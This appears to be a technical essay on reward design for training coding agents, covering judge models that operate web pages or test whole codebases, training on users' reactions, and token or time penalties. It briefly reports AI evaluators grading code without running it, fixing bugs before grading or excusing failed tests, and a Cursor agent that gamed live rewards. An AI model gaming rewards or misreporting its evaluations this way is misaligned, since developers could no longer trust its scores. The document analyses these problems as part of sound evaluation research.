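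A screenshot shows a page in only one state, so the judge has to infer from the code whether a menu opens or a form rejects an invalid address. Because these behaviors depend on what happens when the page runs, Qwen built a second judge that operates the page.

1. **Plan.** A model receives the user's request and a description of the page's elements. It writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, scrolls and form entries.
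2. **Execute.** A program carries out the list in a live browser and records the screen, along with changes to the page and any error messages.
3. **Score.** A judge model compares frames from the recording, together with the source code, with the checklist.

An agent that chose each click after seeing the result of the last one would work more like a human tester. Qwen rejected this design because it costs more to run and because an early mistake can spoil every later step. But a plan made in advance can't adapt, so if the first click opens an unexpected window, the remaining clicks may test nothing.

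Qwen used this judge to choose the best of four pages for each request and trained a model to imitate the chosen pages. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark with human evaluators, and its rating rose from 1,509 to 1,545 on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark. Using the judge as a reward in reinforcement learning also led to higher scores than using the screenshot-based judges, which had rewarded longer code.

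The human evaluation is the better evidence, because the automated ratings are noisy. When Qwen had the judge score the same recordings five times, one model's ratings spanned 22.5 points and another's spanned 26.1, so a gain of 36 points is only somewhat larger than the noise. Each rating is an average over 300 tasks, so the scores of individual pages, which training uses, probably vary much more.

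### An agent that inspects a whole codebase

When the task is to build a complete project from a written specification, even listing what to check takes substantial work. Qwen has a second agent break the specification into a checklist of required functions, write and run its own tests for them, and report the share of items that passed and an overall score.

Early versions of this evaluator often read the code without running it, and gave high marks to projects that did not work as a whole. They sometimes fixed bugs in a project before grading it, or argued that a failed test reflected acceptable behaviour. Better instructions reduced these problems, but a fifth version, with long lists of prohibited commands, did worse than the fourth on most measures.

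To check the evaluator, Qwen used 104 tasks based on existing projects, whose original tests served as an approximate answer key. Several models built the projects, and the evaluator chose from up to four candidates per task. An evaluator running Qwen-Plus picked the candidate with the best test score 57.9% of the time under the first revised instructions and 67.4% under the fourth. The average loss from choosing a worse candidate was nearly the same (0.086 and 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the evaluator made fewer wrong choices, but they were worse on average. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best evaluator, picking the top candidate 70.4% of the time with an average loss of 0.052.

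Qwen prefers the overall score to the checklist's pass rate as a reward, arguing that some items matter more than others. Its results only moderately support this. The overall score tracked the original tests slightly better than the pass rate did under the fourth version of the instructions (a correlation of 0.598 against 0.562), but the pass rate tracked them better under the first three.

The evaluator was modestly useful for selecting training data. Qwen trained a model to imitate about 9,100 projects that the evaluator had scored 8 or higher, which raised the model's score on a held-out evaluation from 11.4 to 23.5. Using the same number of randomly chosen projects raised it to 21.6. Using all 19,050 projects raised it to 24.8, though with more training. A judge of this quality therefore helps most when good examples or computing time are scarce.

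### Three graders in a commercial model

Cognition combined several of these methods to train SWE-1.5. Teo and colleagues describe training environments with three graders: ordinary tests for correctness, rubrics for code quality and the choice of approach, and an agent that tries out product features in a browser. Many environments use all three. Experienced engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the environments. Human experts then tried to earn high scores without doing the work, so that the developers could close any gaps they found. Teo and colleagues say several rounds of this exposed many gaps in the tests and greatly reduced false positives.

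This shows that a company found the mixture practical enough to use in training a commercial product. What the rubrics contributed is unclear, because the announcement gives no weights for the three graders and no comparison with a model trained on tests alone. Teo and colleagues describe the training as relatively small-scale and expect stronger effects on code quality from later models.

### Good rankings, doubtful comparisons

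Most of these results measure how well a judge predicts test outcomes. That is a reasonable first check, since a judge is of little use if it can't tell working code from broken code. But the reason to use judges is to assess what tests leave out, and the natural standard for that is human opinion. Qwen compared its screenshot-based judge's scores with human annotations on pages that eight models built for 671 requests, using two different models as the judge.

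| Judge model | Rank correlation with people | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on "battles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 24 of 28 | 40.4–41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 34.2–36.1% |

The third column restates a second correlation that Qwen reports (Kendall's τ of 0.714 and 0.786), assuming no two models tied. Both judges rank the eight models much as people do. They agree with people far less on individual "battles", presumably comparisons of two pages built for the same request, and the judge whose ranking is closer to people's agrees with them less than the other judge does.

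The agreement figures in the last column are hard to interpret because Qwen doesn't define a battle or say how ties count. If every comparison had a winner, a coin flip would agree with people half the time and both judges would do worse, which is hard to reconcile with their rankings. More probably, people called many pairs equal, while a judge that averages scores over some 26 items almost never produces an exact tie. If people declared ties in half of all comparisons, a judge that missed every tie but got 80% of the other comparisons right would have an overall agreement of 40%, so the published figures are consistent with a fairly good judge as well as a poor one.

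A judge can rank models well even if it is often wrong about individual pages, because its errors average out. If a judge prefers the better model's page only 55% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an over 99% chance of favouring the better model on most of 671 requests. An accurate ranking of models is therefore weak evidence that the individual judgements behind it are accurate.

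Training depends on those individual judgements, because GRPO compares rollouts of a single task. As with faulty tests, a judge's random errors do less harm than a consistent preference for, say, longer code. The comparisons are also harder than those in the human study, because rollouts in a GRPO group come from the same model and are often alike, while pages from eight different models may differ a great deal.

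Shum and colleagues found that a reward model's ability to pick the best attempt is not enough for training either. Using reward model A to choose among finished rollouts raised the resolve rate by 4.7 points, and using model B raised it by 4.5. But when the two models supplied the rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

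A and B had differed on two other measures. One is the chance that a passing rollout scores higher than a failing one, which was 9.5 percentage points higher for A. The other is calibration, or how closely scores match actual success rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the rollouts it scores at 0.7 pass. A's calibration error was about a third of B's. Picking the best of many rollouts tests only the top score, but in training every score in the group affects the update.

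The experiment compared only one pair of models, and they differed in several ways, including the source of their training data and its balance of passes and failures, so it doesn't show which property caused the collapse. Subtracting the group average also removes some calibration errors. If a judge scores every rollout in a group 0.2 too high, the advantages stay the same, but errors that differ between rollouts of the same task distort them.

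For two of the coding models tested, the final SWE-RM model scored a passing rollout above a failing one about 77 to 78% of the time. That figure pools all 500 tasks, so it includes comparisons between a pass on an easy task and a failure on a hard one. GRPO only compares rollouts on the same task, where the accuracy could be lower. Qwen compared candidates within each task when it tested its codebase evaluator. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, assuming it gave no tied scores, but the candidates came from different models.

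Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences between judge scores. Suppose a group has two rollouts that both pass the tests, and a judge scores them 0.97 and 0.95. With the reward from *SWE-RM*, they earn 1.97 and 1.95. The mean is 1.96 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had passed and the other had failed, even though the difference in scores may be pure noise. Developers want judges precisely for groups like this, where the tests can't separate the rollouts, but none of these studies measured how often a judge ranks two passing patches as a maintainer would.

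## The case for learning from users' reactions

Once an agent has real users, its developer can also look at how they react, such as by telling it to undo a change, pasting in an error it caused, or building on the result. Developers who want to base the reward on these reactions argue that the person who asked for the work knows best whether the agent did it, and that a judge model only approximates that person's judgment. Qwen adds that people often can't state all their requirements until they see a result that fails to meet one. Users then state that requirement when they complain, whereas a rubric written beforehand will miss it.

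Reactions also come from real work, whereas developers who train on tests must choose or rewrite tasks so that a program can grade them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its Composer models on live use. They argue that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer.

Few users give the agent a score, so the developer has to work one out from what they write and do.

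### From a reply to a label

Qwen collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at its own company used a coding assistant for their daily work. Each session consists of rounds, each containing one user message and the assistant's full response. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds. A judge model, Qwen3.6-Plus, labelled all 535,737 rounds according to what the user's message implied about the previous response.

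The judge has to cite the words that support each label, and it labels unclear messages neutral. If a user asks for a new feature without mentioning the last one, the label is neutral because nothing shows that the user checked the earlier work. A request for a new field "based on this data structure" is labeled positive because it builds on what the assistant produced. An error message from running the assistant's code counts as negative even if the user adds no comment. A message that praises one part of the work and faults another also counts as negative.

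A separate label records whether the user's verdict was fair. Suppose the assistant can't read a file because another program has locked it, and the user calls this ridiculous. The verdict is negative but unfair, and Qwen's guidelines say to discard it or give it less weight. If a user approves a function after reading only its first line, and the function will call itself forever, the verdict is positive but unfair, and the guidelines say not to use the response as a good example. The judge rated 98.9% of users' verdicts as fair and flagged about 0.8% of the complaints as unfair.

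Excluding the first message of each session, which has no earlier response to react to, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. That is roughly 82,000 complaints and 14,000 signs of approval among 410,000 replies. The judge also recorded a reason for each complaint.

| Reason | Share of complaints | Example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | 56.6% | A height limit on a page still had no effect |
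| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed the wrong button |
| Omission | 8.9% | Users of the program couldn't delete a record |
| Overaction | 6.3% | The assistant changed colours without being asked |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | An installation ran for almost half an hour with no response |
| Communication | 2.1% | A report was hard to follow |

Most complaints are about code that doesn't work, which good tests might also have caught. Complaints about overaction are closer to what tests miss. In one, an engineer asked why the assistant had ignored a method written specifically for the job. But the list has no category for code that is hard to read or maintain. When several reasons apply, the judge records only the one highest in the table, so the table understates how often the lower ones occur.

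### Three ways to train on the labels

GRPO compares several rollouts of the same task, but a user normally sees only one response to each request. Qwen also decided against training a reward model on users' reactions, because the agent could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Instead, it trained directly on the recorded sessions and compared three methods.

Plain fine-tuning ignores the labels and teaches the model to imitate every response. Training lowers the loss

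**L = −average of log π(yₜ)**

where π(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ, given everything before it.

Reweighted fine-tuning multiplies each token's term by a weight w that depends on its label:

**L = −average of w · log π(yₜ)**

Qwen used weights of 1.2 for positive reactions, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones. The model therefore still learns to imitate responses that users rejected, but less strongly.

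The third method, Span-KTO, can make the model less likely to produce a rejected response. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses marked good or bad, without needing pairs to compare.

1. The training program divides each session into spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens with the same label. A span normally covers the response to one request.
2. For each positive or negative span, it measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. It does this by comparing the current model π with a frozen copy of the original, π₀: **r = Σ [log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ)]**.
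3. It subtracts a running average z of these values across spans, which gives **a = r − z**.
4. The loss for a positive span is **−λ₊ · σ(βa)**, and for a negative span **−λ₋ · σ(−βa)**. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the loss responds, and the two λs set how much each kind of span counts.
5. Neutral tokens get the plain fine-tuning loss.

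If a rejected response has 2,000 tokens and the current model gives each one a probability 1% higher than the frozen copy does, r is about 20. With z = 0, λ₋ = 1 and Qwen's preferred β of 0.01, the loss is −σ(−0.2), or −0.45. If training makes each token 1% less likely than in the frozen copy, r falls to about −20 and the loss to −0.55. Since training lowers the loss, it makes the rejected response less likely.

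Qwen tested the three methods on five benchmarks, including three SWE-bench sets (Verified, Pro and Multilingual) and OctoBench, which measures how well an agent follows the instructions built into its tooling.

| Benchmark | Plain | Reweighted | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Average of the three SWE-bench sets | 41.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |

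The largest gain came on the fifth, the company's internal Aone-bench, where Span-KTO scored 28.1% and plain fine-tuning 14.8%, a difference of 13.3 points.

All three methods used the same sessions, so these results suggest that the labels contain useful information. How much they help depends a lot on the settings. When Qwen doubled β to 0.02, Span-KTO's average on the SWE-bench sets fell to 43.8%, below that of reweighted fine-tuning. Lowering the weight on rejected responses from 0.8 to 0.5 cut the average for reweighted fine-tuning from 44.4% to 35.1%. The published SWE-bench scores use the settings that did best on those same benchmarks, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Qwen reports these comparisons only for the SWE-bench sets, so tuning is a less likely explanation for the gain on Aone-bench.

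Qwen also had a judge model score how well the agents avoided the behaviour behind each kind of complaint on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks the agents failed to solve, the score for avoiding inefficiency was 34.5% higher with Span-KTO than with plain fine-tuning. Qwen thinks the Span-KTO agent gave up pointless retries sooner. If so, learning from complaints can save some tokens without a length penalty, though a judge's score is weaker evidence of savings than a token count.

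### Training on live use

Qwen's method learns from old sessions, while Cursor's learns from users' live reactions. Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab on which suggestions users accept or reject. Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, whose users react to whole changes made by an agent.

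Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, and runs its standard evaluations to check that the new version isn't worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

The speed matters because reactions are most useful for training the model that provoked them. The signal is noisy, so the developers need large batches to see any progress. Reactions to an older version would make training harder still, and the model would be more likely to overdo a habit.

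Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different users different ones. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. The announcement gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It does say that the rewards come from users' responses and partly from the agent's edits, so the first two measures may be close to what the training was optimizing. If they are, the test confirms that the training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the code improved. (The agent also found ways to game the live rewards.)

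Live training supplements Cursor's other methods. Cursor did the main training of Composer 2, the next version, in simulated sessions, where it added rewards for coding style and communication.

### When users say nothing

More than three quarters of the user replies in Qwen's data contain no clear verdict. A user who moves on to the next request may be satisfied, or may not have looked at the last result. Qwen leaves neutral responses out of the preference part of Span-KTO but still trains the model to imitate them, so in practice the method treats the lack of a verdict as mild approval.

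Cursor can learn from what users do as well as what they write. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a signal even when the user writes nothing. This signal is also ambiguous, because people may keep code they have never read.

### Flaws that users miss

Users can only react to problems they notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a series of short programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the available checks didn't catch. Although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A developer training an agent on those reactions would have rewarded most of the faulty solutions.

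The seven participants who described themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Qwen's senior engineers might therefore do better than the average participant, but these groups are small, and even the advanced programmers missed 43%. Participants also seemed more attentive just after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which its code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Users could therefore complain about a flaw in one session and approve code with the same flaw in another.

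Each of these tasks involved a single function, and real changes are often much larger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define verifiability as how often a user's judgement of the agent's output agrees with the truth:

**V = expected agreement between the user's verdict and the correct verdict**

By this definition, users' reactions are a good reward only when V is high. Wang and colleagues give several reasons why V may be low. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches are consistently longer than the reference patches, so the user has more to check. Tests that the agent wrote along with the code don't necessarily help, because the user also has to check whether the tests capture the request. Wang and colleagues also cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from agents and the most trouble reviewing the agents' work.

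Some harmful actions, such as reading a file that contains passwords, never appear in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

Collecting more reactions doesn't solve this because the most harmful errors follow a pattern, as they do with faulty tests. Supporters can instead propose making the work easier to check. Wang and colleagues want agents to present evidence suited to the task, such as a preview of a web page or a summary of how a data-processing program treats missing values. This would help users directly and make their reactions a more accurate reward.

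### Flaws that surface later

Some flaws become visible only when someone has to change the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When the participants later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their initial advantage disappeared. Their reactions after the first task alone would have overstated how much the agents helped.

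Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks in the background, users will respond less often, but to a complete result, which should make each response more informative. Even so, this feedback would come too early to reveal problems caused by poor structure, which can take months to appear. Long-term evidence of quality is hard to combine with fast updates. Cursor could wait half a year to see which edits survive, but at one update every five hours, the model that wrote them would by then be hundreds of versions old.

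### Whose reactions, and who interprets them

Qwen's data comes from senior engineers at one company. They can explain clearly what went wrong, but they may also share habits that programmers elsewhere don't. The gains on public benchmarks show that at least some of what the model learned carries over to work outside the company. The much larger gain on the company's own benchmark could also come from the model learning local ways of working. Jackson and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because a developer could use an organization's reactions to adapt an agent to its conventions.

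Qwen's method still relies on a judge model to turn users' words into labels. Supporters can fairly defend the positive, neutral and negative labels, because recognizing "revert it" as a complaint is much easier than deciding whether a patch is good. That defence is less convincing for the fairness label, which requires the judge to decide whether the user was right about the work while seeing only a summary of the assistant's tool calls. Qwen points out that 60.8% of rounds in failed sessions were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same judge labelled both the rounds and the sessions, so this shows that it was consistent but not that it was correct.

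Users' reactions also provide little information about token use. Complaints about inefficiency make up about 1% of the replies in Qwen's data, and the examples are mostly about waiting, repeated corrections or cumbersome solutions. An engineer whose employer pays for the agent may never see how many tokens it used. If two rollouts take the same time and produce the same code, the user has no reason to react to them differently, even if one used several times as many tokens.

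## The case for charging the agent for its tokens

Users rarely react to tokens they never see, so their feedback does little to make an agent use fewer. Some developers therefore subtract an amount from the reward for the resources a rollout used, so that a successful rollout earns more if it used fewer resources.

The argument for charging the agent for its tokens starts with the growth in token use that Li and colleagues measured when they trained models with tests as the only reward. Token use also grew on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Their smallest model went from 4.0 to 7.6 million tokens per task, while its resolve rate rose from 20% to 22%. Before the training, it used about 20 million tokens for each issue it solved. After the training, it used about 180 million additional tokens for each additional issue it solved.

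This growth makes the agent slower and more expensive for users. It also makes training slower and more expensive for developers, who have to generate the long rollouts. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a small coding agent at Microsoft Research. The agent wrote more with each round of training, which made each round more expensive, and versions that produced very long rollouts were harder to improve.

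### Length penalties for reasoning models

Length penalties became common with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Rewarding such a model only for correct answers tends to lengthen the reasoning, and the model may keep checking an easy sum long after solving it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI called this overthinking in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) and added a length term to the reward. For response i to a problem, the term is

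**λᵢ = 0.5 − (length of i − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)**

The shortest response in the group gets +0.5 if it is correct, and the longest gets −0.5. Wrong answers can still be penalized for length but get no reward for being short, so the model can't earn a bonus by giving up early. Moonshot added this length reward only after a period of ordinary training, because it slowed learning at the start.

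Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers 0 and each correct answer

**1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)**

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct answers to the same problem. As before, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a correct answer earns about 0.95 if it is one standard deviation shorter than the mean and about 0.85 if it is one standard deviation longer. Since α is always below 1, even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

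Comparing answers only within one problem avoids penalizing answers to hard problems more just because they need more reasoning. After 100 training steps, a model with 7 billion parameters used about half as many tokens on simple word problems, 30% fewer on a harder set and 16% fewer on competition problems, with little change in accuracy. It saved the most tokens where long reasoning was least useful. Arora and Zanette could produce models that used more or fewer tokens by retraining with different values of α.

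Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the choice of length into the prompt instead, so that one model could serve several budgets. They told the model to think for a certain number of tokens, varied that number from problem to problem, and used the reward

**R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α · |target − length|**

With their α of 0.0003, a correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. The model's average length came within about 3% of the target on maths problems, but was off by 20 to 40% on other questions. In a second version, the target was an upper limit, and a correct answer earned more if its length was well below that limit. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with both rewards in turn, at limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

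The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward for a correct answer. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), naively mixing such a penalty with the correctness reward often lowers performance.

### What to charge for

A reasoning model answers a maths problem in a single response, so the response's length is a fair measure of the compute it used. A coding agent rereads its history on every call, and this accounts for most of the tokens it processes. The developer therefore has to decide what to count, and the choice changes which rollouts look wasteful.

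Take the two rollouts from the beginning, one with seven calls and one with 44, where each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Suppose that the agent writes 500 of these and the other 1,500 are new input, mostly tool results. The provider charges 1 unit for each token of new input, 0.1 for each token it reads from the cache, and 4 for each token of output. The bill for the long rollout is then

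**66,000 × 1 + 1,892,000 × 0.1 + 22,000 × 4 = 343,200 units**

| What the developer counts | 7 calls | 44 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 3,500 | 22,000 | 6 |
| New input tokens | 10,500 | 66,000 | 6 |
| Cached input tokens | 42,000 | 1,892,000 | 45 |
| All tokens, equally weighted | 56,000 | 1,980,000 | 35 |
| The bill, in units | 28,700 | 343,200 | 12 |

The user's bill for the long rollout is 12 times the bill for the short one. If the developer penalizes only output tokens, the long rollout's penalty is six times as large as the short one's, and if every token counts equally, it is 35 times as large. Cached input makes up 55% of the long rollout's bill, even at a tenth of the normal price.

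These ratios also depend on the provider. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists Cursor's Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $2.50 for output. At those prices, the long rollout would cost about 47 cents and the short one about 2 cents, a ratio of 21, and cached input would account for 81% of the long rollout's cost. A penalty that matches one provider's prices can train an agent into habits that don't suit another's.

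Developers can also penalize the agent for tool calls or turns. Both are easy to count and reflect some of the waiting and rereading that a token count may miss. But a call that returns one line then gets the same penalty as one that returns a whole file.

Cutting tokens in one place can raise the total, as the experiment with trimmed tool outputs showed. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, published in September 2026, describes another example. GitHub tested its coding agent, Copilot, with RTK, a tool that shortens the output of shell commands before the agent reads it. When something important was missing, the agent took extra turns to recover it, and each turn included the whole history again. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, although GitHub says this applies only to the set-up it tested.

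The 44-call rollout shows how easily this can happen. If a tool removes 500 tokens of new input from every call, the bill falls by 20%, from 343,200 to 273,900 units. If the missing text then leads to seven extra calls, the bill rises to 344,250 units, slightly more than it was without the tool.

GitHub concludes that developers should measure the cost of the completed task rather than of each tool call. This supports charging the agent for the whole rollout during training. An agent charged only for its own output has no reason to avoid reading a huge file, and one charged only for tool calls can write pages of reasoning between them.

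GitHub's results also support a rival approach, which is to remove waste from the software around the model without retraining anything. GitHub tested four such changes with users:

| Change | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Compress repetitive output, such as installation logs, but leave source code intact | 5.5% |
| Remove unused line numbers from files the agent reads | 3.1% |
| Shorten the instructions for starting helper agents | 2.9% |
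| Deliver the results of background work without a separate request | 2.3% |

GitHub detected no material loss of quality from the final versions. A developer can make changes like these quickly and reverse them if they fail, which is harder with a habit learned in training. But this software can't predict that a file will be irrelevant or that a fourth test run is unnecessary. The agent decides whether to open the file or run the tests again, so supporters of token charges want training to influence those decisions.

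### Composer 2's curved penalty

Cursor applies a length penalty to the whole rollout when it trains Composer 2. The penalty grows with the agent's effort, but each additional unit of effort costs less than the one before:

**C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))**

Here x measures effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Effort is a weighted sum of six quantities:

- thinking tokens
- tokens in tool calls
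- tokens in tool outputs
- tokens in the final message
- the number of tool calls
- the number of turns.

With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Going from 0 to 3 units of effort raises C by 2(√4 − √1) = 2. Going from 99 to 102 units raises it by 2(√103 − √100), or about 0.3. Three units of effort therefore raise C almost seven times as much at the start of a rollout as they do after the first 99 units.

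Cursor chose this shape because users notice extra work more on easy tasks. Someone who asks the agent to rename a variable will notice three unnecessary searches, but the same searches hardly matter in a job that takes hundreds of tool calls. The penalty rises steeply at first, which gives the agent a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly. It then flattens, so the agent can keep working on a hard task without losing much reward for each additional step.

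This reasoning compares equal amounts of extra effort. But two attempts at a long task usually differ by many more steps than two attempts at a short one. Given the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found between runs of the same task, it is also worth checking what doubling the effort costs:

| Curve, with k = 1 | 0 → 3 | 99 → 102 | 3 → 6 | 99 → 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (a straight line) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 99 |
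| q = 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
| q close to 1 (a logarithm) | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| q = 2 | 0.75 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.005 |

With q = 0.5, doubling a long rollout adds about six times as much penalty as doubling a short one. The curve puts much less pressure on the agent to save tokens on long tasks than a straight line would, but a wasteful attempt at a long task can still lose more reward than one at an easy task. When q is close to 1, doubling adds about the same penalty to both, and when q is well above 1, it adds more on easy tasks. Cursor doesn't publish the k and q it uses, the weights of the six quantities, or the size of the penalty relative to the reward for success, so the balance in the actual training is unknown. It also doesn't say whether failed rollouts are penalized.

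Cursor found that penalties of this kind led the agent to develop efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Reading four files in one turn takes as many calls as reading them one by one, but it saves three turns, and the model processes the conversation once instead of four times before it gets all the files. The formula has no separate term for resent input, so the penalty on turns may partly account for it.

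### The rewards alongside the penalty

A penalty like this gives the agent a reason to leave out anything that uses tokens, including things the user wants. Thinking and the final message both add to x, so an agent could reduce x by thinking and explaining less. Cursor combines the penalty with rewards for coding style and communication. It also penalizes specific misuses of its product's tools, such as creating a to-do list and not finishing the items. The developers watch for new behaviors during training and occasionally add rewards in response.

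These additional rewards can protect useful output that a token penalty would otherwise discourage. If a clear explanation takes 200 tokens, the reward for communication has to exceed the penalty for those tokens, or training will favour leaving the explanation out. The developer therefore has to set the rewards and the token penalty together. Cursor describes the additional rewards as ways to improve users' experience, and doesn't report how much any one of them contributes.

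The published results don't show what the length penalty contributes either. Cursor ran Composer 2 and its rivals on CursorBench, a benchmark it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Composer 2 used about as many tokens as other models of similar accuracy. It cost much less per task, but that could come from using a cheaper model rather than from shorter rollouts. A comparison with a version trained without the penalty would help separate the two. Cursor kept the general approach for Composer 2.5, which it rewarded for brevity and elegance as well as success, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

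### FrogNano's free allowance

Kim and colleagues charge the agent only after it has used up a free allowance of N tokens. A successful rollout with n tokens earns

- **1** if n ≤ N
- **1 − α · ln(n/N)** if n > N

A failed rollout earns 0 regardless of its length. Suppose, for illustration, that N is 10,000 and α is 0.2. A success with 8,000 tokens earns the full reward, one with 20,000 earns 0.86, and one with 40,000 earns 0.72. Above the allowance, each doubling lowers the reward by another 0.14. A long enough success could earn less than a failure, but with these values it would have to use almost 1.5 million tokens.

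The count n includes everything the agent writes (reasoning, messages and tool calls) but not the text that tools return. The agent therefore doesn't lose reward when a test suite prints a long error log. It also doesn't gain any reward by reading less.

Composer 2's penalty applies from the first unit of effort, so it affects even very short rollouts. FrogNano's rule gives the agent no incentive to economize on a task it can solve within the allowance. Kim and colleagues also discard any group in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, so the penalty acts only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. This prevents the penalty from becoming the only signal in a group, but it also means the agent gets no training in economy on tasks it always solves, where cutting back would probably carry the least risk.

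The developers trained FrogNano in five rounds and introduced the penalty in the third. They then ran the model from each round on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Tokens written per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| After round 2 | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| After round 3 (penalty introduced) | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| After round 4 | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| After round 5 | 19,300 | 62.9 |

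In the third round, the agent wrote 19% less while its resolve rate kept rising. The number of steps also rose, then almost doubled over the next two rounds. If each step adds a similar amount to the history, doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input that the agent rereads, which FrogNano's penalty doesn't count. The agent may well have become more expensive to run in the third round, even though its penalized output fell.

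FrogNano also made fewer parallel tool calls as training went on, whereas Composer 2 learned to make them. It last made them often in the second round, and by the end its rate of parallel calls was only 1.7%. A penalty that doesn't count turns gives the agent little reason to combine calls. The penalty's effect is hard to isolate, though, because the training tasks changed in every round and the developers raised the turn limit before the fifth. On the third round's training tasks, the number of tool calls actually fell from 52.2 to 38.6 per rollout.

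Kim and colleagues later restored the model's habit of making parallel calls by fine-tuning it on rollouts that contained them. This raised the rate of parallel calls to 17.7% and cut the average number of steps by about a third, but it also lowered the resolve rate by about two points. The result suggests that much of the extra interaction was avoidable.

### Charging for time

A user who is waiting for an answer cares more about minutes than tokens. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open models, includes completion time in the reward, citing the deadlines of real work. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes this as a reward based on wall-clock time, the time that passes while the agent works. According to BestHub's *How MiniMax’s Forge Architecture Achieves 40× Faster Agent RL Training*, the reward uses relative completion time and is meant to make the agent work in parallel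 and choose the fastest route.

A reward based on time can discourage some delays that a token penalty misses. An agent that runs a ten-minute test suite after every small edit may use few tokens, but it keeps the user waiting. A time-based reward increases if the agent runs only the relevant tests until the final check, or reads other files while the suite runs.

Time is a noisier measure than token count. The same actions take longer on a busy server, which the agent can't control. Comparing rollouts of the same task removes some of the noise, because they all use the same test suite, but it can't remove delays that affect only one of them. Saving time can also use more tokens. Three helper agents may finish a search in a third of the time, but the user pays more because each one reads the same background material.

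Cursor's prices give a rough idea of what speed can cost. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5's fast mode costs six times as much as its normal mode for new input and output, and 2.5 times as much for cached input. The 44-call rollout would cost about $1.47 in fast mode, compared with 47 cents.

### Letting the user choose the effort

Users differ in how much they would pay to save time, so no single penalty suits everyone. Many commercial models therefore offer effort levels, which control how much work the model puts into a task. When Cursor compared Composer 2 with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it plotted each of those models at low, medium and high effort.

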